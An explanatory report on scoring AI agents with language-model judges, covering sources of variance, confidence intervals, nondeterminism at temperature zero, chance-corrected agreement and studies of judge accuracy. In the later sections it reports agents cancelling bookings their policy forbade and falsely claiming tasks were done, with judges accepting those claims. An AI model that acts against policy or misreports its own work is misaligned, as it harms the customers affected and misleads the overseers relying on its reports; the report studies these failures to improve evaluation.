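# Scoring AI agents with language-model judges: repeated runs, confidence intervals and paired comparisons

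## What a judge's score measures and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a booking system. People who build or buy agents want to know how often they succeed. Sometimes a program can check whether an agent succeeded, for example by running tests on code the agent wrote. Often nobody can write such a program, so evaluators have a second language model, called the judge, read a record of the agent's work and return a verdict. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI capabilities.

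An evaluation usually produces one number, such as "agent B succeeds on 67% of tasks". The number would have been different with other tasks, another attempt by the same agent, another call to the same judge, or another judge. Pollsters and examination boards have dealt with this kind of problem for a century, and most of their tools work here too, but they don't correct for a judge that is wrong in the same direction every time.

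### What the judge receives

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates two things an evaluator might grade. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation.

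A judge can receive only the agent's final answer, the whole trajectory, some evidence of the end state, or a mixture of these, usually with the task instruction and some criteria. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is its context and ŷ is the verdict. Facts about the world that are in neither x nor C therefore cannot inform the verdict. A judge that has only the trajectory cannot tell a real reservation from a claimed one unless a tool result in the trajectory shows whether the reservation was made. The survey also covers a newer class of judges that fetch the missing evidence themselves, by rereading files or querying the database before they decide.

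A judge that looks only at the end state can miss harm done along the way. For example, it would pass an agent that booked the right flight but also emailed the customer's passport number to a stranger. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, therefore has the judge assess every step. The judge must identify which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent makes progress on it. Trajectories can run to hundreds of steps, so this is much harder than grading only the final screen.

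Language-model judges came into use because earlier grading methods have limits, as You et al. describe. Human graders are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, are cheap and reproducible but need a target written in advance. A research agent's report and a support agent's tone towards an angry customer have no such target. Where a program can check the outcome, evaluators should generally prefer that to a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls this kind of check the cleanest signal available. It also identifies the false pass, a failed run that the judge marks as a success, as a particularly serious mistake for judges that work from trajectories.

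### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric judging

In pointwise judging, the judge grades each output on its own. With a typical prompt, such as the one in *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge receives the instruction and the trajectory, writes a detailed analysis, and then gives a final verdict of true or false in a fixed format. With other pointwise prompts, the judge gives a grade on a scale, such as 1 to 10.

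In pairwise judging, the judge receives two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. The result doesn't show how good either output is, since the judge may be choosing between two failed bookings. Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. Anand (2026) ran pairwise judging on chatbot answers in both orders in *Ask Which, Not How Good* and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

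A rubric breaks the verdict into criteria. In *MyPCBench* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, the judge (a small Gemini 3.1 model) runs once per criterion and is given the complete action history and every screenshot each time. The benchmark reports two scores from the same verdicts, and they could differ widely. If a task has four equally weighted criteria and the agent meets three, the task adds 0.75 to the rubric score and nothing to the "perfect rate", which counts only tasks where every criterion passes.

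### Two agents and 200 tasks

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which agents A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A pointwise judge grades each attempt once, as a pass or fail. A passes 124 tasks (62%) and B passes 134 (67%).

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| A fails | 30 | 46 | 76 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

The judge gave agents A and B the same verdict on 150 of the 200 tasks, so B's five-point lead comes entirely from the other 50, of which B won 30 and A won 20. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the lead is only weak evidence that B is better.

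"Better" might mean better on these 200 tasks or better on the kind of task they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and shows that they need different intervals. Some pairs of models differ clearly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of tasks. Most people choosing between A and B care about future tasks, so generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure. "Passes" means that this judge marked the run as a pass, which can happen even when the agent did not succeed.

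### Where the error comes from

The first source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. The 200 tasks are a sample, and another 200 of the same kind would contain more or fewer that suit B. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example where this is the only source. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets a random 50 right and another a random 52, and both give the same answers every time. The number each model gets right still has a standard deviation of 5 over fresh samples of questions, so a gap of 2 is not evidence that either model is better.

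The agent is another source of uncertainty. When A runs again on the same task, it may search for a different phrase, open a different page and reach a different result. With one run per task, the table shows a task that A passes half the time as either a pass or a fail.

A judge's verdict on the same output also varies between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

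The choice of judge and prompt is a different source of variation because it is made once and affects every verdict. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much across three judge models as across reruns of one. On faithfulness to a source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. The prompt's effect depends on what changes in it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that prompt wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance on a safety benchmark, compared with 43.8% for the choice among three judges. But Messing only paraphrased the prompts, keeping the rubric and answer format fixed. Yorke changed those as well, and one set of instructions lowered the overall score by about four points.

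Last comes systematic error that any plausible judge would share, such as a weakness for trajectories that end in a confident summary.

These sources respond very differently to a bigger evaluation:

| Source of error | More tasks | More agent runs per task | More judge calls per output | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks sampled | shrinks | stays | stays | |
| Agent runs | shrinks | shrinks | stays | |
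| Judge calls | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | |
| Choice of judge and prompt | stays | stays | stays | several judges and prompts |
| Error that judges share | stays | stays | stays | human labels, checks of the end state |

The table is a simplification, because a judge's task-specific biases do average out over many tasks. Its general leniency and its bias toward one agent's style remain.

Messing and Anand both write the random part as a sum, in versions with more terms than are needed here. For a single judge, the variance of an agent's score is roughly

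T/n + R/(n·k) + C/(n·k·m) + J

where n is the number of tasks, k the agent runs per task and m the judge calls per output. T, R and C are the variances that come from tasks, runs and calls, and J is the variance in average strictness among the judges that an evaluator might reasonably have picked. With several judges, J divides by their number. It never divides by n.

Suppose, using invented values, that for agent A, T is 0.14, R is 0.08 and C is 0.016. (For pass-or-fail verdicts, they have to add up to 0.62 × 0.38, about 0.236.) Without J, a score from 200 tasks, with one run per task and one judge call per run, has a typical error of 3.4 percentage points. Five judge calls per output reduce that only to 3.3, while five agent runs per task, each judged once, reduce it to 2.8. If judges also differ in strictness by 3 points, J is 0.0009. With one run and one call, the typical error is then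 4.6 points for 200 tasks and 3.2 for 2,000. An evaluator who ignores J would report 1.1 for the larger evaluation. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, where the usual 95% intervals covered the true value less and less often as the number of items grew.

Comparing two agents removes part of this problem. If a judge is 5 points too strict with both agents, B's lead over A doesn't change. A judge that is especially strict with A does distort the comparison, and Anand calls this agent-specific bias the system-by-judge term. It almost disappeared when Anand's judges chose between two answers, but when they graded single answers from 0 to 5, it was large enough to limit the differences a one-judge benchmark could detect, however long the benchmark was.

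### Standard error, interval, reliability, validity

The "typical error" above is called the standard error. It is the standard deviation an estimate would show over repetitions of the whole evaluation. For A's 62%, it is 3.4 points with J left out, so a result of 59% or 65% would be unremarkable if someone ran A again on 200 new tasks of the same kind with the same judge. Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score, as researchers in other sciences do.

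A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. It usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 55% to 69% for A and 60% to 74% for B. The true value here is the rate at which this judge would pass the agent over all tasks of this kind, not the rate at which the agent actually succeeds.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions. Suppose the judge grades B's 200 trajectories a second time and 20 verdicts change, 10 in each direction. The score is 67% both times, but the test-retest disagreement is 10%. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that the judge's individual verdicts are stable.

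Validity is how far a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, uses a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high: perfectly consistent, and never right. The same thing can happen to the comparison of A and B. Suppose the judge gives identical verdicts however often it runs, and suppose someone then inspects the end state of every attempt:

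| | True successes | Successes the judge passes | Failures the judge passes | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 112 | 110 | 14 of 88 | 124 |
| Agent B | 110 | 108 | 26 of 90 | 134 |

The judge almost never marks a real success as a failure, but it passes more of B's failures than A's, perhaps because B ends its runs with more confident statements. Its test-retest disagreement is zero, yet it ranks B above A even though A succeeded slightly more often. Ten more calls per trajectory would repeat the same error, and 2,000 more tasks would produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong difference.

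The false-pass rates in this table are plausible. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports that a judge called once per answer approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers it received. Those were answers to single questions, so the range may not hold for agent trajectories. Mouzouni's formula for a judge's expected squared error does apply to trajectories. It splits the error into a variance, part of which falls with repetition, and a squared bias, which more calls and more agent samples do not change.

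### Why temperature zero does not make a judge repeatable

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every candidate token a score. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but on hosted models it often doesn't. Yorke's judge ran at temperature zero on a pinned model version.

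The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model does a huge number of additions for every token, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one scores higher.

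The order of addition can change between two identical requests mainly because of batching, as Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. The low-level routines (kernels) split their sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. The order of addition, and with it the rounding, therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can neither see nor control. People usually attribute the variation to graphics chips, whose many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gives the same bits each time, and the operations that generate text typically avoid the kind of addition that depends on which core finishes first.

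In He's experiment, the open model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the kernels were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such divergence matters for a judge because many judging prompts, including *AJ-Bench*'s, ask for an analysis before the verdict, and two calls may diverge at any token of that long text. Agents are even more exposed to this, because each step feeds into the next.

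Later work broadly accepts this diagnosis. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the cache of earlier computations can also alter what the kernels receive, so the whole serving system has to be repeatable. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced divergence across hardware and software settings to low numerical precision, and reduced it by storing the model in 16-bit numbers and calculating in 32-bit ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) identifies a simpler cause, which is that a provider may release a new version of a model under the same name without announcing it.

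Some methods make a model's output repeatable, but they can slow the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto slower, rewritten kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%, which may explain why few commercial services offer repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) gets the same repeatability by controlling batch size, and runs 15 to 324% faster than the rewritten kernels. People who host the judge on their own machines can use such methods, but with paid calls to a hosted model it is safer to assume that verdicts will vary.

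Caching can also make a judge look more repeatable than it is. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeat calls returned byte-for-byte identical responses, because a gateway between the software and the models was returning stored copies of earlier responses. Only the response identifiers showed that they were copies.

Even real repeatability removes less uncertainty than it seems to. Messing notes that always taking the top token gives one fixed answer even when the model assigns another answer nearly the same probability, which hides the uncertainty. Miller warns against lowering an agent's temperature for the same reason, using the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, the variance of a single answer is 1/4. Differences between questions contribute 1/12, and randomness in the model's answers contributes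 1/6, which repeated runs can average away. At temperature zero, the model always passes or always fails a given question. The variance is still 1/4, but it all comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs cannot reduce it.

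## Checking the judge against people and against the final state

Checking whether a judge's verdicts are correct requires an independent account of what happened in each run, because running the judge twice shows only whether it is consistent. That account can come from people who read the trajectories or from a program that inspects the state the agent left behind. Three recent studies used both, and neither was a perfect reference.

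### Labelling a sample by hand

The first step is to write a definition of success precise enough that two people working separately would apply it the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone task that reads "Start chatting in message". The benchmark counts opening a new conversation as success, but judges failed the run because the agent had sent no message. Both readings are reasonable, and using a better judge would not settle which one applies.

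"Success" may also combine several questions. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), people answered three questions about each customer-service conversation: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The answers differ for an agent that confirms the right cancellation and then cancels a different booking.

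Evaluators then sample trajectories from every system in the comparison, including both successes and failures. If 90% of runs succeed, a random sample of 50 contains about five failures, too few to estimate how often the judge passes failed runs. Nobody knows yet which runs failed, so evaluators oversample likely candidates, such as runs the judge failed or runs on which two automatic checks disagree. Im drew 120 of 2,160 conversations this way.

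Unequal sampling has to be corrected with weights. In the invented example, the judge passed 258 of the 400 runs by A and B and failed 142. Suppose people label 50 of each. From the true counts given earlier, about 8 of the 50 passes and 49 of the 50 fails would be real failures, so the judge seems to catch 49 of 57 failures, or 86%. The true figure is 138 of 178, or 78%. Each labelled pass stands for 5.2 runs and each labelled fail for 2.8, and weighting the labelled runs by these numbers brings the estimate back to 78%.

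Two people then label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or which agent produced the run. How often they agree shows how well defined the question is. Wang and colleagues' labellers agreed on 88.4% of phone-agent runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.3% agreement on the web-agent runs that two experts labelled. Im's two labellers agreed on task correctness in 84% of conversations but on policy compliance in only 65%, although both had the same policy document. If people agree that rarely, the definition needs work before disagreements with the judge can be treated as the judge's errors.

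The labellers settle their disagreements by discussion and keep the original labels. Im's two labellers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. Im repeated the analysis using only the labels on which both had initially agreed. The main results held for task correctness and database changes, but the ranking of evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im makes no claim about that ranking.

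### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people label 100 trajectories and find 90 successes and 10 failures. Three invented judges grade the same runs:

| Judge | Successes passed (of 90) | Failures passed (of 10) | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 88 | 8 | 90% | 0.24 | 98% | 20% | 0.18 |
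| Balanced | 81 | 1 | 90% | 0.59 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |

All three agree with people on 90 of 100 runs, even though the first does no judging. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges warns of this case and recommends metrics that correct for chance.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement, e, that two graders would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lenient judge passes 96% of runs and people pass 90%, so by chance they would both pass 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of runs and both fail 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, which makes e 86.8%. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868), or 0.24.

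Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Youden's J is their sum minus one. A judge that passes runs at random with any fixed probability gets a J of zero, because it passes successes and failures at the same rate.

Unlike J, kappa changes with the proportion of successful runs, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. If the balanced judge graded 50 successes and 50 failures instead, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.80, while J would stay at 0.80. Im's labellers saw the same effect when they narrowed their definition of policy compliance and labelled again. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement too. Kappa is therefore useful for comparing two people's labels on one sample, but poorly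 suited to comparing judges across benchmarks with different success rates.

J doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so it should be reported with sensitivity and specificity. Estimating these takes enough successful and failed runs. The lenient judge's specificity of 20% was estimated from ten failed runs, so its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%.

These figures have to be worked out for each agent separately. In the invented example, the judge's verdicts match the true outcomes on 89% of the 400 runs, which sounds respectable. Its sensitivity is 98% for both agents. But its specificity is 84% for A and 71% for B, and that gap is what put B ahead. (Known error rates can also be used to adjust the scores, which a later section covers.)

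### Position, length and self-preference

Hand labels show that a judge makes mistakes. To find out why, evaluators change one feature of the output, keep its quality fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested for three biases this way in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and evaluators still check for those biases first.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested position bias by calling GPT-3.5 twice on the same question to get two similar answers, then asking judges to choose between them. All the judges tested, including GPT-4, showed strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks B's trajectory 70% of the time when it comes first and 58% when it comes second. The average, 64%, estimates the judge's preference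 for B, and the 12-point gap is the effect of position. Some evaluators count a win only if the same output wins in both orders. Randomising the order takes half as many calls and also balances out position bias in the average, but it leaves individual verdicts biased.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes position bias as relatively easy to address, but it persists. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that read both images and text differed widely in how consistent their preferences stayed when the order of the answers changed. This order check doesn't apply to a pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time.

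Length bias is harder to deal with. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing numbered lists with repetition to test whether judges would prefer the longer versions. *MM-JudgeBias* ran a similar test using wordier answers with the same meaning, and the added length affected the judges even more than a change of order did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the size of the effect varied by model family, so a correction tuned on one company's model may fail on another's.

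In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that automates such tests. It makes outputs longer or shorter without changing their content, paraphrases them, or changes only the layout. They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none was reliable across all their benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested layout, changes such as extra blank lines harmed the judges' performance most. The tool can also edit an agent's trajectory so that it breaks a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 such edits, and each of three other judges caught 14. A gap of three transcripts is weak evidence that one judge is worse than another. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited transcripts before they could be used, so the tool saves less labour than one might expect from automation.

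*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends normalising for length to reduce length bias. One way is to model the verdict as a function of the system and the difference in length, then estimate the preference at equal length. But if B's reports are longer because B checked more sources, this adjustment removes part of B's real advantage. With agents, it is simpler to require a final message of fixed length, or to withhold the message from the judge when the question is only whether the booking exists.

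Self-preference is a judge's leniency towards its own output, or towards output from models of its own family. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether it existed, because they had little data and the differences were small. Later studies report it more often. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model tested favoured itself to some degree, GPT-4o less than most, and models built on Qwen showed signs of favouring one another. Such a bias could also distort comparisons between models and people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples of such tasks. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge that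 favoured model output could hide a shortfall like this, so an evaluation that compares agents with people should also include human work in its labelled sample.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own output may really be better, or its failures harder to spot. Wang and colleagues found that their GPT-5-mini judges passed 23.3% of the failed runs by the GPT-5-mini agent and 8.7% of those by other agents, but judges built on other models also passed GPT-5-mini's failures more often than other agents' failures. After subtracting those judges' average gap, the excess leniency was 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 7.8. By the same calculation, Qwen judges were 8.8 points harsher on their own family. One judge design showed an excess of 11 points for GPT-5-mini, but this was based on 56 failed runs and the interval barely excluded zero. Self-preference may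 be weaker when judges grade trajectories as pass or fail than when they choose between pieces of writing, though one study with two model families is not enough to establish this.

As a precaution, evaluators usually choose a judge from a different model family than the agents. This is easy and worth doing, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, even those from other families. When the agents come from several families, no single judge is neutral. Google's guidance recommends using at least two different judge models, and a table of each judge's leniency towards each agent would show whether family affects the scores.

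### Four evaluators on the same 2,160 conversations

Im's study shows how inaccurate a stable judge can be. It uses the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can read and change a database. Each part has a written policy, and in many tasks the right response is to refuse. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 conversations, or episodes.

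In one of them, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it.

Four automatic evaluators graded every episode, each from different information. The benchmark's own scoring, which Im calls native scoring, compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the customer's reason for calling and the transcript with its tool calls, but no answer key or policy. It cut each tool result after 600 characters and removed the middle of very long transcripts. A second version of the judge also received the full policy. The last evaluator, a simple program that calls no model, fails an episode if the task called for a change to the database (a "write") and none happened, or if one happened and the task didn't call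 for it.

When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with native scoring on 56.2%. The judge was far more lenient than native scoring. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

That alone doesn't show which of them was wrong, because an answer key can be too narrow. The 120 hand-labelled episodes do. Im also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, on those 120 with untruncated transcripts. Im reports false passes and false fails as shares of all episodes. Dividing them by the weighted shares of real failures (43%) and real successes (57%) gives these approximate figures for task correctness:

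| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 80% | 84% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Write check | 97% | 50% | 0.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 97% | 8% | 0.04 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with policy | 100% | 13% | 0.13 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 77% | 70% | 0.46 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 26% | 100% | 0.26 | 0 |

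A J of 0.04 means that the GPT-4.1-mini judge's verdicts gave almost no information about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The judge agreed with people on 58% of episodes, and a judge that passed every episode would have agreed on 57%. Its 98.2% self-agreement is unsurprising, since a judge that passes nearly every episode will nearly always give the same verdict again.

The last column counts the episodes in which people confirmed that the agent had made a change it should not have. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im suspected that the shortened transcripts had hidden the evidence and repeated the test with complete ones. The judge still passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. GPT-4.1, the larger model of the same generation, passed 9 and 10 respectively.

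GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better, and its errors were balanced between false passes and false fails, but it still passed 6 of the 11 episodes with forbidden writes. Given the policy, it caught all 11, so a test on forbidden writes alone would have given it a perfect score. However, it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct on all three questions, up from 11 of the 55 without the policy. The policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

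The write check's strong results aren't quite comparable with these, because the check uses one item from the answer key, which the judges never saw. Its perfect record on forbidden writes also follows from how Im defined them, as bad decisions in which a write occurred although the answer key expected none. The check doesn't examine the content of a change. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people found a wrong decision about the database, mostly because the agent made a change that the task called for but made it wrongly or at the wrong moment. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the whole transcript, was not significantly better than the check on either task correctness or database changes.

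The study has only eleven forbidden writes, all three of its judge models come from one company, and the second labeller was Im's colleague. On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than a rule that calls every episode compliant. The exact rates will not carry over to other agents and prompts. But forbidden writes are not rare in this setting. Without safeguards, they occurred in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones.

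### Web and phone agents

In Im's study, the answer key was the best automatic evaluator, but Lù and colleagues found a case where an answer key was badly wrong. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks, had experts label each one, and compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' official rules.

The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts called successful. Many rules match text too literally. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine may answer in a full sentence that names Acadia National Park, and the rule fails that answer because it accepts only the bare name. The judges instead passed too many failed runs. None reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs they passed were failures.

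The effect on scores is easiest to see on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks (success rates in %):

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The judge overrates every agent and the rules underrate every agent, yet both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while experts score GPT-4o nine points higher. Agreement between a judge and a program therefore doesn't prove that either is right. The judge overrated GPT-4o by about 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL by 19, so these real data show the same agent-specific leniency as the invented example.

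Lù and colleagues' examples suggest that some of the leniency comes from the judge believing an agent's false claims or accepting an unfinished task. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent opened the wrong product but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed repeatedly to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent was asked to buy cereal but only put it in the shopping cart, and the judge passed it.

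Wang and colleagues' study from August 2026 uses newer judges and asks a practical question: which measure of judge quality tells an evaluator that the judge will rank agents correctly? They had people label 931 trajectories of agents operating Android phones, taken from six benchmarks. Six judging methods, each run with five models, gave 30 judges, and their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Each judge then estimated a success rate for each of 24 agents, where an "agent" is one of four models on one of the six benchmarks. Wang and colleagues measured how well each judge's ranking of the 24 matched the ranking from human labels, and correlated that with several measures of the judge's quality:

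| Measure of judge quality | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and balanced accuracy averages sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it ranks judges in the same order and would have the same correlations.

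Precision, the measure that Lù and colleagues emphasised, did not predict the ranking. A judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. One of the GPT-5-mini judges had the highest precision of all 30, at 92.3%, but it recognised only 63.8% of real successes and misestimated success rates by 16 points on average. Another judge on the same model had a lower precision of 88.3%, but it recognised 95.1% of real successes and its average error was 5 points. Precision matters when people use a judge to select training examples, because every false pass then teaches the agent something wrong.

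The differences between F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy are too small to matter here, partly because 53% of the runs were successes. When most runs pass, accuracy can mislead, as in the table of three judges, and balanced accuracy is safer. The ranking task was also fairly easy because human-labelled success rates across the 24 agents ranged from 14% to 89%. Part of that spread came from differences in the benchmarks' difficulty. A judge that ranks these agents correctly may still fail to separate two agents with success rates of 62% and 67%.

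Wang and colleagues also found that the kind of mistakes a judge makes depends on the model behind it. They looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, there were 48 such runs, mostly successes that the judges marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges marked as successes. Changing the model can therefore make an evaluation lenient instead of strict even if the prompt stays the same, so the new judge needs its own check against human labels.

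### What to show the judge, and when to use a program

The three studies suggest which parts of a trajectory a judge needs to see. For phone agents, Wang and colleagues found that showing the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. Judges that saw only the last screenshot missed tasks the agent had completed before moving to another screen. With the same total number of pixels, judges did worse with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones. Adding a text list of the elements on each screen barely helped in most configurations.

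Giving a judge more input can lower its precision. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge both the final screenshot and a text version of the page, it was less precise than with the screenshot alone.

Shortening the judge's input is risky too. One of Im's safeguards used a model to check the evidence before each database change, but the model saw a digest with only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model kept rejecting a legitimate change and the safeguard blocked it. A judge given the same digest could make the same mistake. If a transcript has to be shortened, it should still include the full results of tool calls that establish identity, status or permission.

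The agent's own account of its work is the most doubtful input to give a judge. It helps the judge follow a long run, but it also contains the false claims that misled Lù and colleagues' judges. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points but did not improve Qwen's. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) graded a question-answering system with and without the record of its internal checking step, and some grades changed although the answers were the same. A sensible default is to give the judge the actions and tool results, to leave out or clearly mark the agent's statements about its own success, and to test both versions on the labelled sample.

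The same test should cover the policy, since whether it helps depends on the judge, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 40 wrongly failed episodes show. An evaluator who tries several versions of the prompt should use one part of the labelled sample to choose a version and the rest to measure J, because the best of ten versions will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

A program should replace the judge wherever the evaluator can determine success by reading the final state. For the flight-booking agent, a query can check whether a reservation exists for the right passenger, flight and date, and whether any other booking changed. On AndroidWorld, one of the phone benchmarks, scripts that inspect the state of the device had a precision of 98.6% and recognised 87.2% of successes, a far larger share than the web benchmarks' rules recognised. A live service usually has no answer key, but the operator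 can often specify for each type of request whether the database should change, which is enough to run Im's write check.

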